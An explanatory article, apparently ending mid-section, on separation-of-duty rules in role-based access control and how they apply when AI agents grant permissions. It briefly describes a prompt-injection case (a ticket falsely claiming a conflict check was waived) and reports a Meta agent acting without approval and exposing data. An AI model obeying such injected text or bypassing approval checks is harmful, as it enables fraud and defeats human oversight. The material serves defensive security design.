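# Separation of duty constraints for AI agents holding administrative privileges

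## What is separation of duty, and what changes when an AI agent grants access?

Separation of duty (SoD) means that a sensitive task requires at least a stated number of different parties. A cheque that needs two signatures is an everyday example. Banks and armies used the idea long before computers, sometimes calling it the "two-man rule", and company auditors still look for it when checking whether one employee could steal money and hide the theft. Researchers in access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data and systems, have turned the idea into rules that software can check.

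Companies have begun to give part of the access administrator's job to AI agents, programs that use a language model to read a request and then act on it. An agent can approve a series of requests that are each reasonable but together let one or two people complete a task that should require three. Permissions that are each acceptable alone but together allow this are called a toxic combination.

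*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, lists eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, separation of privilege, is based on a point Roger Needham made about computers in 1973: a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Once the lock is shut, the two keys can be given to different people, organisations or programs, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. Because the principle guards against accidents as well as deliberate abuse, it applies to an AI agent whether or not anyone suspects the agent of bad intentions.

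The best-known commercial example comes from Clark and Wilson, who in 1987 made SoD central to controlling fraud and error in business. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, retell it as a purchase in four steps: ordering goods and recording the order, logging the invoice and checking it against the order, confirming that the goods have arrived and match the invoice, and authorising payment. Most firms don't need a different person for each step, since the person who places the order may reasonably log the invoice too. Li and colleagues therefore suggest requiring at least three people for the whole task and barring anyone from both ordering goods and authorising payment for them.

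Clark and Wilson also explained that the computer cannot do this checking alone because it normally has no sensors in the warehouse, so it cannot tell directly whether its records match the world. Giving each step to a different person provides an indirect check. An AI agent that works from tickets has the same limitation as the computer.

### Users, roles and administrators

Most large organisations use role-based access control (RBAC), in which permissions belong to roles and people receive them by joining roles, rather than one by one. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) contains the definitions behind the later American standard. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on a protected object, such as a file or a database table. A role is a job function, together with its authority and responsibility. A user can have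 many roles, and a role can have many users. When somebody changes jobs, the administrator swaps one role for another instead of revoking and reissuing each permission.

Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a role is called senior to another if it includes all of that role's permissions. In Li and colleagues' purchasing firm, every department role is senior to a general role called Employee, so a member of Finance has all the permissions that every employee has. A session is a period of work in which one user activates some or all of their roles.

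Ferraiolo and colleagues limited "user" to human beings for simplicity, though they noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". Saltzer and Schroeder's older term, "principal", is broader and covers AI agents. A principal is whatever the system grants authorisations to, and is therefore the unit of accountability.

An administrative privilege is a permission to change who holds which permissions, for example by assigning a role. It needs separate treatment because someone who holds it may be able to do more than the current list of permissions shows. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a man called O'Hara could ever read file X requires checking whether he has access now, then whether he may change the list of people with access, then whether he may change who may change that list.

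### Holding permissions and granting them

An AI agent can violate SoD by holding a toxic combination itself, just as a clerk would if they could both order and pay. The older rules still apply as long as the company gives the agent its own identity and counts it as a principal. In November 2025, Microsoft widened the preview of Entra Agent ID, which gives new agents a built-in identity and gives the company an inventory of them. Microsoft also warned that agent sprawl can quickly lead to excessive permissions.

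An access-administration agent, which handles access requests and can carry out the grants itself, is in a different position. It may have no right to order, log, receive or pay for anything. An auditor who looked at its account would find one modest privilege, the right to assign roles, and no toxic combination. Yet with that privilege the agent can give a toxic combination to somebody else. This is the harder problem, because the damage appears in other people's permissions. (The two positions merge if the agent may assign roles to its own account, and its reach grows again if it may edit the roles themselves.)

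AI agents already grant access. Meta (2025) described a "data-owner agent" for its data warehouse. One part of it handles permission requests under a written procedure supplied by the data's owner, and another configures the team's access rules without waiting for a request. A Meta talk the following year, summarised online by the engineering conference @Scale (2026), describes what happens when an agent is denied permission. Previously, the user filed a ticket and waited hours or days. Now, where policy permits, an access-management tool sorts the request, falls back to a narrower grant if that is enough, and approves it automatically. Meta's engineers defend this partly on security grounds, arguing that people use workarounds when the approved route is slower.

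Agents of this kind are also sold commercially. In February 2026, ServiceNow, whose software runs IT help desks, launched its Level 1 Service Desk AI Specialist. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (2026) lists provisioning application access among its tasks. *ServiceNow unveils Autonomous Workforce & EmployeeWorks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the product runs around the clock and passes a case to staff when it reaches its limits or needs approval. It was available to customers by May, according to KMWorld's *ServiceNow streamlines Autonomous Workforce to every business function*. Fortune (2026) reported that ServiceNow's own specialist resolves service-desk cases 99% faster than human agents. That figure covers service-desk cases in general and does not measure the quality of access decisions.

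Other designs leave the final decision to a person. Microsoft's Access Review Agent, for example, collected information on who had access to what and proposed decisions to human reviewers. Microsoft scheduled its public preview to end on 27 March 2026. Researchers, meanwhile, are pushing towards more delegation. *LLMAC* (2026) proposes letting a language model both make access decisions and explain them.

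### Six tickets

Li and colleagues describe a purchasing firm with four permissions (order, goods, invoice and payment) and five department roles. Engineering and Quality can order, Warehouse confirms goods, Accounting records invoices, and Finance pays. Suppose an access-administration agent handles the firm's tickets one at a time, and each comes with a manager's approval and a good reason.

| Ticket | Grant | Permission gained | Who can now complete all four steps? |
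|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice joins Warehouse | goods | Nobody; three permissions have no holder |
| 2 | Alice joins Finance | payment | Nobody; order and invoice have no holder |
| 3 | Bob joins Accounting | invoice | Nobody; order has no holder |
| 4 | Bob joins Quality | order | Alice and Bob together |
| 5 | Carl joins Engineering | order | Alice and Bob together |
| 6 | Carl covers for Finance | payment | Alice and Bob together; Carl alone can order and pay |

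The firm wanted at least three people involved in every purchase, but after the fourth ticket, two are enough. Alice and Bob can together order goods that nobody needs, log an invoice for them, confirm a delivery that never took place and send the money.

Ticket 4 completes the set of permissions that Alice and Bob hold between them, but it looks harmless because quality staff need to order things. Even a careful reviewer who checked Bob's whole record would find only that he can place orders and log invoices, a pairing the firm accepts. The problem arises only in combination with Alice's permissions, and the ticket doesn't mention Alice. The set requires all of the first four grants, so whichever came last would have completed it.

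Ticket 6 fails differently, by letting Carl both order goods and authorise the payment. Somebody in Finance is going on leave, and Carl's manager has offered him as cover. The request looks sensible on its own, but a reviewer could catch the problem by looking at Carl's existing roles alongside the new one.

Checking each request more carefully would not help much, because both faults come from combinations of grants. Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, holds that every user should have only the permissions that the job requires. It is a good test of one grant against one job, but all six tickets can pass it. *LLMAC* proposes a clear written explanation for every decision, which would give the firm six sound explanations but leave the same two toxic combinations in place.

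Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe a tendency in current models that makes this worse. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that safety training and system instructions set this range for today's AI systems, so a model complies with any request that triggers no hard violation. They worry that when agents pass tasks along a chain, harms that depend on context can spread far down it. The tickets pose the same problem even with a single agent, because their harm depends entirely on context.

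### What a human administrator does differently

A human administrator could make any of these mistakes, and companies had toxic combinations well before they had AI agents. But four things change when an agent takes over access requests.

The most obvious change is volume. An agent that runs all day and approves requests in seconds can grant access far more often between periodic reviews than a human administrator can, and any conflicting combinations of access that result remain in place until someone checks for them.

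Speed creates another problem when several copies of an agent work in parallel. Suppose one copy takes Carl's Engineering ticket while another takes his Finance ticket. Each looks up Carl's current roles, finds no conflict, and makes its grant. Both checks were correct when they ran, but Carl still ends up with both order and payment permissions. In *Data Governance in the World of Agents*, a talk from Meta, Mangtani (2026) argues more generally that security controls designed for people break down when agents act at machine speed and in parallel. The resulting failures she lists include "entitlement creep", the gradual build-up of permissions.

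A subtler loss is the administrator's memory of earlier grants. An administrator who put Alice into Finance on Monday may hesitate over Bob on Thursday. This was never a dependable safeguard, especially in a firm with several administrators, but it caught some cases. A language model starts each ticket with only the text its operators give it, so someone has to decide what history to include. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Access Review Agent considered decisions from earlier reviews and, in some reviews, the history of requests and approvals. An agent could catch the problem in ticket 6 from a record of Carl's own grants, but for ticket 4 it would need everyone else's as well.

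An agent can also be misled by the text of a ticket. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the requester's words as one stream of text, and it can mistake the requester's words for the operator's instructions. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for deliberate attempts to exploit this weakness. Carl's request might contain a line saying that the finance director has waived the conflict check for holiday cover, perhaps in a part of an attachment that no person would read. People also fall for forged approvals, but an attacker can try many wordings on an agent with almost no effort, and one that works may well work on every other copy of the agent.

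Having a person carry out the final step does not by itself restore separation of duty. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reported that an agent at Meta acted without approval and that company and user data became visible to employees who were not authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, a colleague had an agent analyse it, and the engineer followed the agent's flawed advice. The agent gave advice and a human acted on it, so this was not a toxic grant by an access-administration agent. It is still a warning for any design in which a person approves what an agent recommends, because an approver who simply accepts the recommendation exercises no independent judgement.

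Li and colleagues instead put the check before any change to the assignments. The system works out the state of access that would result and makes the change only if that state is safe. With this check, the agent could not have put Bob into Quality at ticket 4. Carl's Engineering role would then have supplied the ordering step, and a purchase would have taken Alice, Bob and Carl, the three people the firm wanted. Ticket 6 would also have failed. The check needs no record of earlier tickets, because the current assignments already contain their results. Persuasive wording in a ticket has no effect on the check if ordinary code performs it outside the language model. However, somebody must write down in advance which permissions must stay apart, and among how many people.

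## How is a forbidden combination of permissions written as a static rule?

The purchasing firm has two requirements to write down. Every purchase must involve at least three people, and nobody may both order goods and authorise payment for them. Li and colleagues express each requirement as a static separation-of-duty policy (SSoD policy), which lists the permissions that a task needs and the minimum number of people it should take to hold them all:

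- e1 = ssod({order, invoice, goods, payment}, 3)
- e2 = ssod({order, payment}, 2)

The policies are static because they limit what people may hold, regardless of what anyone does with it on a particular day.

### The policy and the constraint

The general form is ssod({p1, ..., pn}, k), where k is at least 2 and at most n. A state of access is safe under the policy if no k−1 users together hold all n permissions. If perms(u) stands for every permission that user u has through any role, the condition for every group V of k−1 users is:

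{p1, ..., pn} ⊈ ⋃ perms(u), taken over all u in V

Nothing in this formula refers to roles, so a firm could adopt the policy without using RBAC at all. RBAC systems, however, mostly offer rules about role membership. The commonest declares two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may belong to both. Li and colleagues generalise it to the statically-mutually-exclusive-roles constraint (SMER constraint), smer({r1, ..., rm}, t), where t is at least 2 and at most m. Under this constraint no user may belong to t or more of the m roles. If roles(u) stands for all of a user's roles, including the junior roles that come with a senior one, the condition for every user u is:

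|roles(u) ∩ {r1, ..., rm}| < t

The constraint is much faster to check than the policy because its condition applies to one user at a time rather than to every group of k−1 users.

Li and colleagues call the SSoD policy an objective and the SMER constraint a mechanism for reaching it. Other researchers often blurred the two, and the American RBAC standard uses the name "static separation of duty" for what is really a SMER constraint. (The standard's other rule, the DMER constraint, only stops a user from activating conflicting roles in the same session.)

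If an administrator writes constraints without stating the objective, nobody can tell whether the constraints achieve it. Constraints that achieve it today may also stop doing so when someone attaches a permission to a different role. If a single role carries all four purchasing permissions, no SMER constraint can help, because these constraints limit how many roles a person combines, and anyone with that role needs no other.

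### Applying both to the purchasing firm

After the fifth ticket, the firm's access looks like this:

| Person | Roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, Finance | goods, payment |
| Bob | Accounting, Quality | invoice, order |
| Carl | Engineering | order |

For e2, k is 2, so the groups to check are single people. Nobody in the table has both order and payment, so the state is safe under e2. For e1, k is 3, so the groups are pairs. Alice and Carl lack the invoice permission, and Bob and Carl lack goods and payment. But Alice and Bob together have all four permissions, so the state violates e1.

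Comparing each person's permissions with the two policies would not reveal this, so it may seem odd that SMER constraints, which also apply to one person at a time, can enforce e1. They do it by being stricter with each person than the policy itself is, so that no two people can ever accumulate enough. Li and colleagues give three constraints for this firm:

| Constraint | What it forbids | Ticket it blocks |
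|---|---|---|
| c1 = smer({Warehouse, Accounting, Finance}, 2) | Belonging to any two of the three departments | Ticket 2, Alice joins Finance |
| c2 = smer({Engineering, Finance}, 2) | Belonging to both | Ticket 6, Carl covers for Finance |
| c3 = smer({Quality, Finance}, 2) | Belonging to both | None of the six |

Only Warehouse carries the goods permission, only Accounting carries invoice and only Finance carries payment. Since c1 puts different people in those three departments, it takes at least three people to hold these permissions, and at least as many to hold order as well, which enforces e1. The order permission comes from either Engineering or Quality, and c2 and c3 bar members of either department from Finance, which enforces e2.

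Li and colleagues mistakenly attribute the violation of c1 to Alice's membership of Warehouse and Accounting, but their list of assignments puts her in Warehouse and Finance. Her membership still violates c1, which also covers Finance. Constraint c3 would have applied if Bob, once in Quality, had asked to join Finance.

The constraints take effect earlier than the direct check described in the previous section, which would have stopped ticket 4. When c1 blocks ticket 2, nobody in the firm can yet place an order or log an invoice, so Alice could not complete a purchase even with someone else's help. An agent explaining the refusal to her manager can cite the rule but cannot identify any present danger.

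The firm also has to rearrange its staff, because barring both Alice and Carl from Finance leaves nobody who can pay. Either a fourth person joins Finance, or Carl gives up Engineering to join it and Bob places the orders.

### What the constraints cost

SMER constraints block some harmless assignments. Suppose Alice belongs to Warehouse and Finance, Bob to Accounting, and Carl to Engineering. A purchase requires all three of them and nobody can both order and pay, so this arrangement meets the firm's requirements. The direct check would have allowed it, but c1 forbids it.

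Li and colleagues say that a set of constraints *precisely* enforces a requirement if it blocks every unsafe state and no safe one, except that it may also block states that are safe only because some role has no members. For example, a requirement might be that covering three roles takes at least three people. If one person holds two of the roles and the third is empty, no two people can cover all three, but two can as soon as anyone joins the empty role.

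For a requirement that at least k people must be needed to cover n roles, precise enforcement is possible in only two cases:

- If k is 2, a single constraint forbids anyone from holding all n roles.
- If k equals n, a single constraint forbids anyone from holding two of them.

Li and colleagues prove that no set of SMER constraints is precise when k lies strictly between 2 and n. The firm's first policy is such a case, since it requires three people across four permissions. Whether Alice can safely hold two of the four permissions depends on whether somebody else holds the other two. A rule that restricts each person separately must therefore either forbid some harmless pairs or allow some dangerous ones.

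The next best option is *minimal* enforcement, where no less restrictive set of SMER constraints would also enforce the policy. A policy can have several minimal sets.

### Generating constraints from a policy

Li and colleagues also show how to derive constraints from a policy in two steps, so an administrator does not have to guess a set of constraints and then verify it.

The first step restates the policy in terms of roles. For each policy, the algorithm finds every minimal set of roles that together carry all the listed permissions, and requires at least k people to cover each set. In the purchasing firm, e1 gives two such requirements, because the order permission can come from either of two departments:

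- At least three people must be needed to cover Engineering, Warehouse, Accounting and Finance.
- At least three people must be needed to cover Quality, Warehouse, Accounting and Finance.

In the same way, e2 requires at least two people to cover Engineering and Finance, and at least two to cover Quality and Finance. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) uses this role-level form as its general definition of a static separation-of-duty constraint, with the ordinary pair of exclusive roles as the simplest case. For a pair, the requirement and the SMER constraint are equivalent, which may be one reason people confuse them.

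The second step turns each requirement into a constraint by counting roles. If each person may hold at most j−1 of the listed roles, k−1 people can cover at most (k−1)(j−1) of them, so they cannot cover a list that is one role longer. The algorithm therefore picks any (k−1)(j−1)+1 of the required roles and forbids anyone from holding j or more of them.

With k = 3 and j = 2, the list needs three roles. Each of the firm's four-role requirements allows four such lists, each leaving a different role unrestricted. All four are minimal, and none is less restrictive than another. A five-role requirement would allow eleven choices: ten lists of three roles with a limit of two, and one list of all five roles with a limit of three.

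Li and colleagues leave the choice to the administrator, and it has real consequences. By choosing c1, the firm leaves its ordering departments unrestricted, so Bob may both place orders and log invoices. The firm could instead leave Warehouse unrestricted and adopt these two constraints:

- smer({Engineering, Accounting, Finance}, 2)
- smer({Quality, Accounting, Finance}, 2)

This pair enforces e1 and makes c2 and c3 unnecessary, because it already keeps both ordering departments out of Finance. On the six tickets it gives the same results as the direct check: Alice may join Finance, Bob may not join Quality, and Carl may join Engineering but not Finance. However, it stops anyone from both ordering goods and logging the invoice for them, which the firm was happy to allow, while letting one person confirm a delivery and pay for it. An agent could run the algorithm instantly, but it couldn't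 determine from the tickets which pairing the firm would prefer.

The crudest way to avoid the choice is to make every pair of roles mutually exclusive. Li and colleagues prove that this enforces any policy that SMER constraints can enforce. In the purchasing firm, though, every department role is senior to Employee, so anyone who joined a department would belong to two mutually exclusive roles. This would enforce the policy, but no one could work in any department.

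*Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty* (Chen and Li, 2006) presents algorithms that avoid this outcome. In the paper, a set of constraints is compatible with the role hierarchy if every role can still have at least one member. This is true exactly when no constraint with limit t lists t roles that share a common senior role, since anyone in the senior role would violate that constraint.

The running example has four permissions, p1 to p4, and no user may hold all four. Role r1 grants p1, r2 grants p2, r3 grants p3 and p4, r4 grants p3, and r5 grants p4. Role r4 is senior to r1 and r2, so its members also receive p1 and p2.

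| Constraints | Effect |
|---|---|
| smer({r1, r2, r3}, 3) and smer({r1, r2, r4, r5}, 4) | Enforce the policy and leave every role usable |
| smer({r3, r4}, 2) and smer({r1, r2, r5}, 3) | Fail, because one user can hold r1, r2 and r3 and so all four permissions |
| smer({r1, r3}, 2) and smer({r2, r5}, 2) | Enforce the policy but block a user who holds only r1, r3 and r5 and lacks p2 |
| smer({r1, r2}, 2) | Enforces the policy, but nobody can ever hold r4 |

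The failing set looks about as thorough as the successful one, so an administrator could easily read it through and approve it. This is a good reason to generate constraints with an algorithm, whether the administrator is a person or an AI agent.

### Kuhn's condition

Constraints on roles can fail if the firm doesn't know which roles carry which permissions. Kuhn's 1997 paper *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* shows how a user can get an excluded role's permissions through other roles. Suppose roles P and Q are mutually exclusive, and Q carries permissions b and c. Role R also carries b, and role S also carries c. A user in P cannot join Q but can join R and S, and so gets all of Q's permissions.

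Kuhn's remedy is complete exclusion, under which no other role in the system may carry any privilege of a mutually exclusive role. Kuhn proved that when a firm divides a task's privileges among mutually exclusive roles and maintains complete exclusion, no single user can obtain all of those privileges. This corresponds to an SSoD policy with k = 2, so it would cover e2 but not e1. Partial exclusion is weaker and requires only that each role in an exclusive pair has at least one privilege that the other lacks. Kuhn showed that it is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

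The purchasing firm doesn't meet the stronger condition, since Engineering and Quality both carry the order permission. Its constraints still work because c2 blocks one way of combining that permission with payment and c3 blocks the other. Complete exclusion is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Its advantage is that nobody has to trace each way the permissions could be combined.

Kuhn also suggests a tidier arrangement that gives each sensitive privilege its own role, from which other roles inherit it. The firm could create a Purchaser role with the order permission and make Engineering and Quality senior to it. The single constraint smer({Purchaser, Finance}, 2) would then replace c2 and c3, because members of both departments would count as purchasers. It would also cover any later department that inherited Purchaser, but no constraint would cover a new role that received the order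 permission directly.

Kuhn also showed that no role can be senior to two mutually exclusive roles, so a system with even one exclusive pair cannot have a usable "root" role containing all the others. A company that wants to give its agent such a role for convenience must first remove its exclusions.

### How companies write the rules

Large companies use a much simpler language than the one researchers developed. Groll, Kern and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven experts from six organisations with between about 300 and 33,000 employees for *A Framework for Managing Separation of Duty Policies*. Every mutual exclusion the experts described involved just two roles or two permissions, and none used a larger set or a limit above two.

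Li and colleagues show that an administrator can rewrite any SMER constraint as several smaller ones. For example, c1 becomes three pairs: Warehouse with Accounting, Warehouse with Finance, and Accounting with Finance. Pairs can also enforce any policy that SMER constraints can enforce, though they often block more harmless role assignments. But the three pairs don't state the objective, so nobody reading them could tell that the firm wanted three people in every purchase, or which pair it could safely drop after a reorganisation.

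Long lists of pairs are also hard to maintain. Five of the six organisations therefore used SoD classes, which are named groups of conflicting duties such as "Payment Transactions" and "Internal Audit". Compliance staff decide which classes conflict and record the conflicts in a matrix, while the people who know each application assign its permissions to classes. This division of labour suits the problem because a correct rule takes both legal knowledge and knowledge of the applications, as *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) points out.

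The purchasing firm would need only four classes, one for each step, and four conflicts. Goods, invoice and payment would conflict with one another, and ordering would conflict with payment. The four conflicts become five exclusive pairs when written as roles, because two departments can place orders.

Groll and colleagues analysed data from a bank with about 4,500 employees, where 14 classes and 32 conflicts expanded into 12,295 pairs of exclusive roles. Instead of those pairs, staff had to maintain 529 items, counting the classes, the conflicts, and the permissions and roles to which a class applied. The bank's experts confirmed that the translation was correct. The translation also revealed five roles that the bank would need to split because they mixed permissions from more than one class.

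The matrix's weak point is its neutral class, which never causes a conflict and includes every permission that has no matching SoD class. This suits harmless permissions such as Wi-Fi access. But if someone forgets to classify a new payment permission, an agent that relies on the matrix will find no conflict and grant it to anybody.

### What happens when someone requests a role

Identity-governance products, which companies use to manage and review access, apply these rules to individual requests. Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties*, the documentation for a product called midPoint, describes exclusions between roles that take effect whenever someone tries to assign the second of two conflicting roles, in whichever order they arrive. The company chooses what happens next:

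- Enforcement rejects the assignment with an error.
- Pruning makes the new assignment and removes the old role.
- Approval sends the request to an additional approver, who may allow the conflict.
- Recording allows the assignment but marks it for later review.

Only enforcement and pruning keep the conflicting roles apart. Pruning can cause problems when the administrator is automated. If the purchasing firm used it for c1, carrying out ticket 2 would move Alice into Finance and silently remove her Warehouse role, leaving nobody to confirm deliveries.

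Products differ in how they express a rule. Micro Focus' *Understanding the Separation of Duties Policy Options* describes governance software in which a condition can forbid a user from having all the items on a list or more than one of them. For a list of n roles, these are smer(R, n) and smer(R, 2). The software has no setting for the limits in between, but an administrator can build them by combining conditions, because a user breaks a policy only by matching every condition in it. To forbid any three of five roles, one policy would need five "more than one" conditions, one for each possible list of four roles. Anyone with three of the roles has at least two from every list and breaks the policy, while someone with only two has just one from some lists and does not. According to Okta's *Create separation of duties rules*, each Okta rule has two lists, and a user breaks the rule by matching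 both. A single rule could combine c2 and c3 by putting Engineering and Quality in one list and Finance in the other.

All of these rules test one user at a time, so the firm cannot enter e1 directly as "three people for these four permissions" and has to translate it into c1 first. In Okta, administrators create each rule for a particular application, and the rule does not affect requests submitted before it existed. If the agent has a backlog of tickets, a new rule may therefore miss conflicts already in the queue.

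Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management* describes rules between access packages, which are bundles of permissions that users can request together. Someone who already has one package can neither request an incompatible one nor receive it from an administrator. Unlike in midPoint, the incompatibility applies in only one direction. If an administrator marks package A as incompatible for holders of package B but forgets the reverse, people can still get both by requesting A first. An agent that grants packages in the order tickets arrive would eventually give someone both by accident.

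*Understanding Potential SoD Violations* explains that Micro Focus' software also looks for violations that would arise if a set of pending requests went ahead, which helps with agents that work in parallel. If the company using it requires approval for such cases, the software holds every request that contributes to the violation until someone resolves or approves it. The software should therefore detect the conflict between Carl's Engineering and Finance tickets even if two copies of the agent submit them at the same moment, provided both go through the product's request process.

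In some products, group membership can bypass the constraint. Novell's *Managing Separation of Duties Constraints* says that when group membership causes a conflict, the software always grants an exception and logs it, even if the constraint normally requires approval. Microsoft says its business software does not currently check for conflicts when users receive roles through certain directory groups. An access-administration agent that can edit groups could therefore create a forbidden combination without triggering the approval process, even if it was not trying to evade it.

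### What an exception does to the guarantee

Most of these products allow exceptions, and companies use them. One financial firm in Groll and colleagues' interviews said it doesn't have to resolve every violation and sometimes accepts the risk. Companies can have sensible reasons for this, especially in small departments, and the constraints do block harmless assignments, but an exception can do damage long after someone approves it.

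Under Li and colleagues' definition, constraints enforce a policy if the state is safe under that policy whenever every user satisfies the constraints. Once one user has permission to break a constraint, safety is no longer guaranteed.

Suppose the firm has adopted c1, c2 and c3, and a manager approves an exception so that Alice can join Finance at ticket 2. The manager has correctly determined that Alice's two roles are harmless, since nobody can yet order goods or log an invoice. Ticket 3 then puts Bob into Accounting, and ticket 4 puts him into Quality. Neither ticket breaks any of the three constraints, so no approval request goes out. But Alice and Bob can now complete a purchase between them, so e1 no longer holds.

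An exception for Carl at ticket 6 would be easier to judge. He could both order and pay from that moment, so the approver would know what risk the firm was taking. Exceptions to c1 are harder to judge because their effect depends on what other people receive later. A firm that allows them needs to go back to the direct check, testing each later grant against e1 itself and using everyone's actual roles, including those held by exception. That check would stop Bob at ticket 4.

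Companies can also limit an exception's duration or attach safeguards to it. Micro Focus lets a reviewer set an end date and require compensating controls, which are extra safeguards that apply while the violation continues. The maximum period is 32,768 days, or nearly 90 years, so the company has to choose a sensible limit. Microsoft suggests creating a separate package that combines the conflicting permissions, with a shorter expiry date and more frequent reviews. This makes the exception visible to auditors, but a rule about combining packages will not stop an agent from granting this one package, which contains all the conflicting permissions.

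Who approves an exception matters as much as how long it lasts. Micro Focus has one setting that controls whether people may approve their own potential violations, and another that requires several approvers to agree. If an agent may both request a role for someone and approve the resulting exception, the constraint delays the grant by one step but does not prevent it.

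## What do rules checked at run time add?

A rule that the system checks while people work can be more lenient than a static one. For example, Carl could belong to both Engineering and Finance, as long as he never paid for goods he ordered.

Researchers call rules like this dynamic separation of duty. The American RBAC standard uses the same name for DMER constraints, which stop a user from activating conflicting roles together in one session but do not enforce separation of duty.

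### Why a limit on one session fails

Suppose the purchasing firm replaces its static constraint on Engineering and Finance with a DMER constraint, so Carl may hold both roles. In the morning he starts a session, activates Engineering, orders goods and logs out. In the afternoon he starts another session, activates Finance and pays for them. He never had both roles active in one session, so he kept to the constraint, but he ordered and paid for the goods alone.

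Better configuration would not fix this. Li and colleagues explain that each RBAC session belongs to one user, so a task that needs several users always takes several sessions, and a DMER constraint applies to only one session at a time. Carl doesn't have to log out before starting another session, because a user can have several open at once, as Colantonio, Di Pietro and Ocello note in *An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty* (2008).

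Li and colleagues argue that DMER constraints really serve the principle of least privilege. The standard's text supports this view, describing users as having "different levels of permission at different times". The constraints are still useful because, if Carl opens a malicious attachment while only Engineering is active, the attacker cannot use that session to send money.

The weakness matters more with AI agents because they can start sessions easily. Carl has to log in twice and might wonder why. An agent's operator may start a new session for every ticket, run several copies at once, or let the agent create sub-agents with their own sessions. An agent that held both roles could then order goods in one session and pay for them in another without intending to evade the rule. The copy that pays might have no record that another copy placed the order.

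A DMER constraint doesn't restrict an access-administration agent in this case, because the agent assigns Engineering and Finance to other people and never activates either role itself.

### Bob pays for his own order

Static rules also have a gap, which Li and colleagues illustrate with a user called Bob. Bob has permission to order goods, and he places an order. The company then revokes that permission and gives him permission to authorise payments. The order is still open, so Bob authorises payment for it.

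In the purchasing firm, this would happen if Bob belonged only to Quality and then moved to Finance. The firm's constraint c3 forbids anyone from belonging to both departments, and Bob never does. Access also stays safe throughout the move under e2, the policy that no one person may hold both permissions. An agent that handled the transfer by removing the old role before adding the new one would have broken no static rule. The pruning option in midPoint, which removes a conflicting role when a new one is added, would do the same automatically.

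The static check misses the problem because a list of current permissions doesn't show what Bob did with his earlier ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the company either clear every open task that involves a permission before revoking it, or treat those tasks specially, for instance by keeping a history of who did what. For the first option, an agent that administers access would need to see the open orders in the purchasing system as well as the list of roles.

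Faster administration would make cases like Bob's more common. If an agent grants permissions for an hour at a time, as security teams often prefer, someone could hold the order permission at ten o'clock and the payment permission at eleven. Short grants reduce what each person holds at any moment, but many orders stay open for weeks, so one person could still use both permissions on the same order.

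### Keeping the history with the task

History-based SoD closes this gap by checking each action against the record of who has already worked on the same task. *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) proposed attaching a short expression to each information object, such as an order or a voucher. The expression lists the steps and the role that may carry out each one. As people complete the steps, the system replaces the roles with their names, so the expression gradually becomes a history of who did each step.

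Two years later, Sandhu refined the idea in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (1990) with the example of a voucher for a cheque. A clerk prepares the voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque.

| Step | Who may act at the start | After the approval | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Any clerk | Tom did it | Tom did it |
| Approve | Any supervisor | Dick did it | Dick did it |
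| Issue | Any clerk | Any clerk except Tom | Harry did it |

Tom can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared, but the system refuses if he tries to issue this one. The refusal doesn't depend on his current permissions, so the same rule would stop Bob from paying for his own order after the transfer.

In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland put the rule in its simplest form. A user may carry out a transaction on a data item if the user is authorised for that type of transaction and has carried out no other transaction on that item. They argued that this matches how offices work. A purchasing officer with spare time will enter invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but the officer who entered an invoice never verifies it. A static rule that tied each job to one kind of transaction would forbid both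 kinds of help.

Their implementation is simple too. Each data item has a label with one space for every type of transaction, and each space contains either a user's name or a marker meaning "not yet executed" or "not permitted". Before allowing a transaction, the system checks that the user is authorised and that the user's name appears in none of the other spaces.

At the purchasing firm, this rule would require four people for every purchase, one more than the firm wants. Later systems let a company specify which steps must be done by different people. *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri, 1999) describes a tax refund in which one clerk prepares a cheque, two managers approve it, a third manager collects their decisions, and another clerk issues or voids it. Each requirement becomes a separate rule,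 such as one barring whoever prepared a cheque from issuing it.

The purchasing firm could similarly require three different people to confirm the goods, log the invoice and pay, and bar anyone from paying for their own order. Suppose the agent has approved all six tickets, so that Alice and Bob together hold all four permissions. Bob can place an order and log the invoice, and Alice can confirm the delivery, but the system will then refuse to let Alice pay, so Carl has to. The toxic combination still exists, but Alice and Bob can't use it to complete a purchase on their own.

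This protection works only if every step goes through software that keeps the history and links the order, delivery, invoice and payment as parts of one purchase. If Alice can also pay through a separate banking website that has no record of the orders, the rule has no effect there.

History-based rules can also leave a task stuck. If Carl places the order, Bob logs the invoice and Alice confirms the delivery, nobody is left to pay, because Alice has already taken part and Carl ordered the goods. Working out whether enough suitable people remain to finish a task is itself a hard problem. Nash and Poland suggest letting somebody else redo an earlier step. Bob could place Carl's order again under his own name, which would free Carl to pay. They compare this to crossing out a signature so that another person can sign, and they warn that without such an option people will borrow each other's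 passwords. But the second signature is valuable only if the second person looks at the document. An agent with access to Bob's account could redo the step automatically, and the record would look the same as if Bob had checked the order himself.

### Long-lived records and automatic decisions

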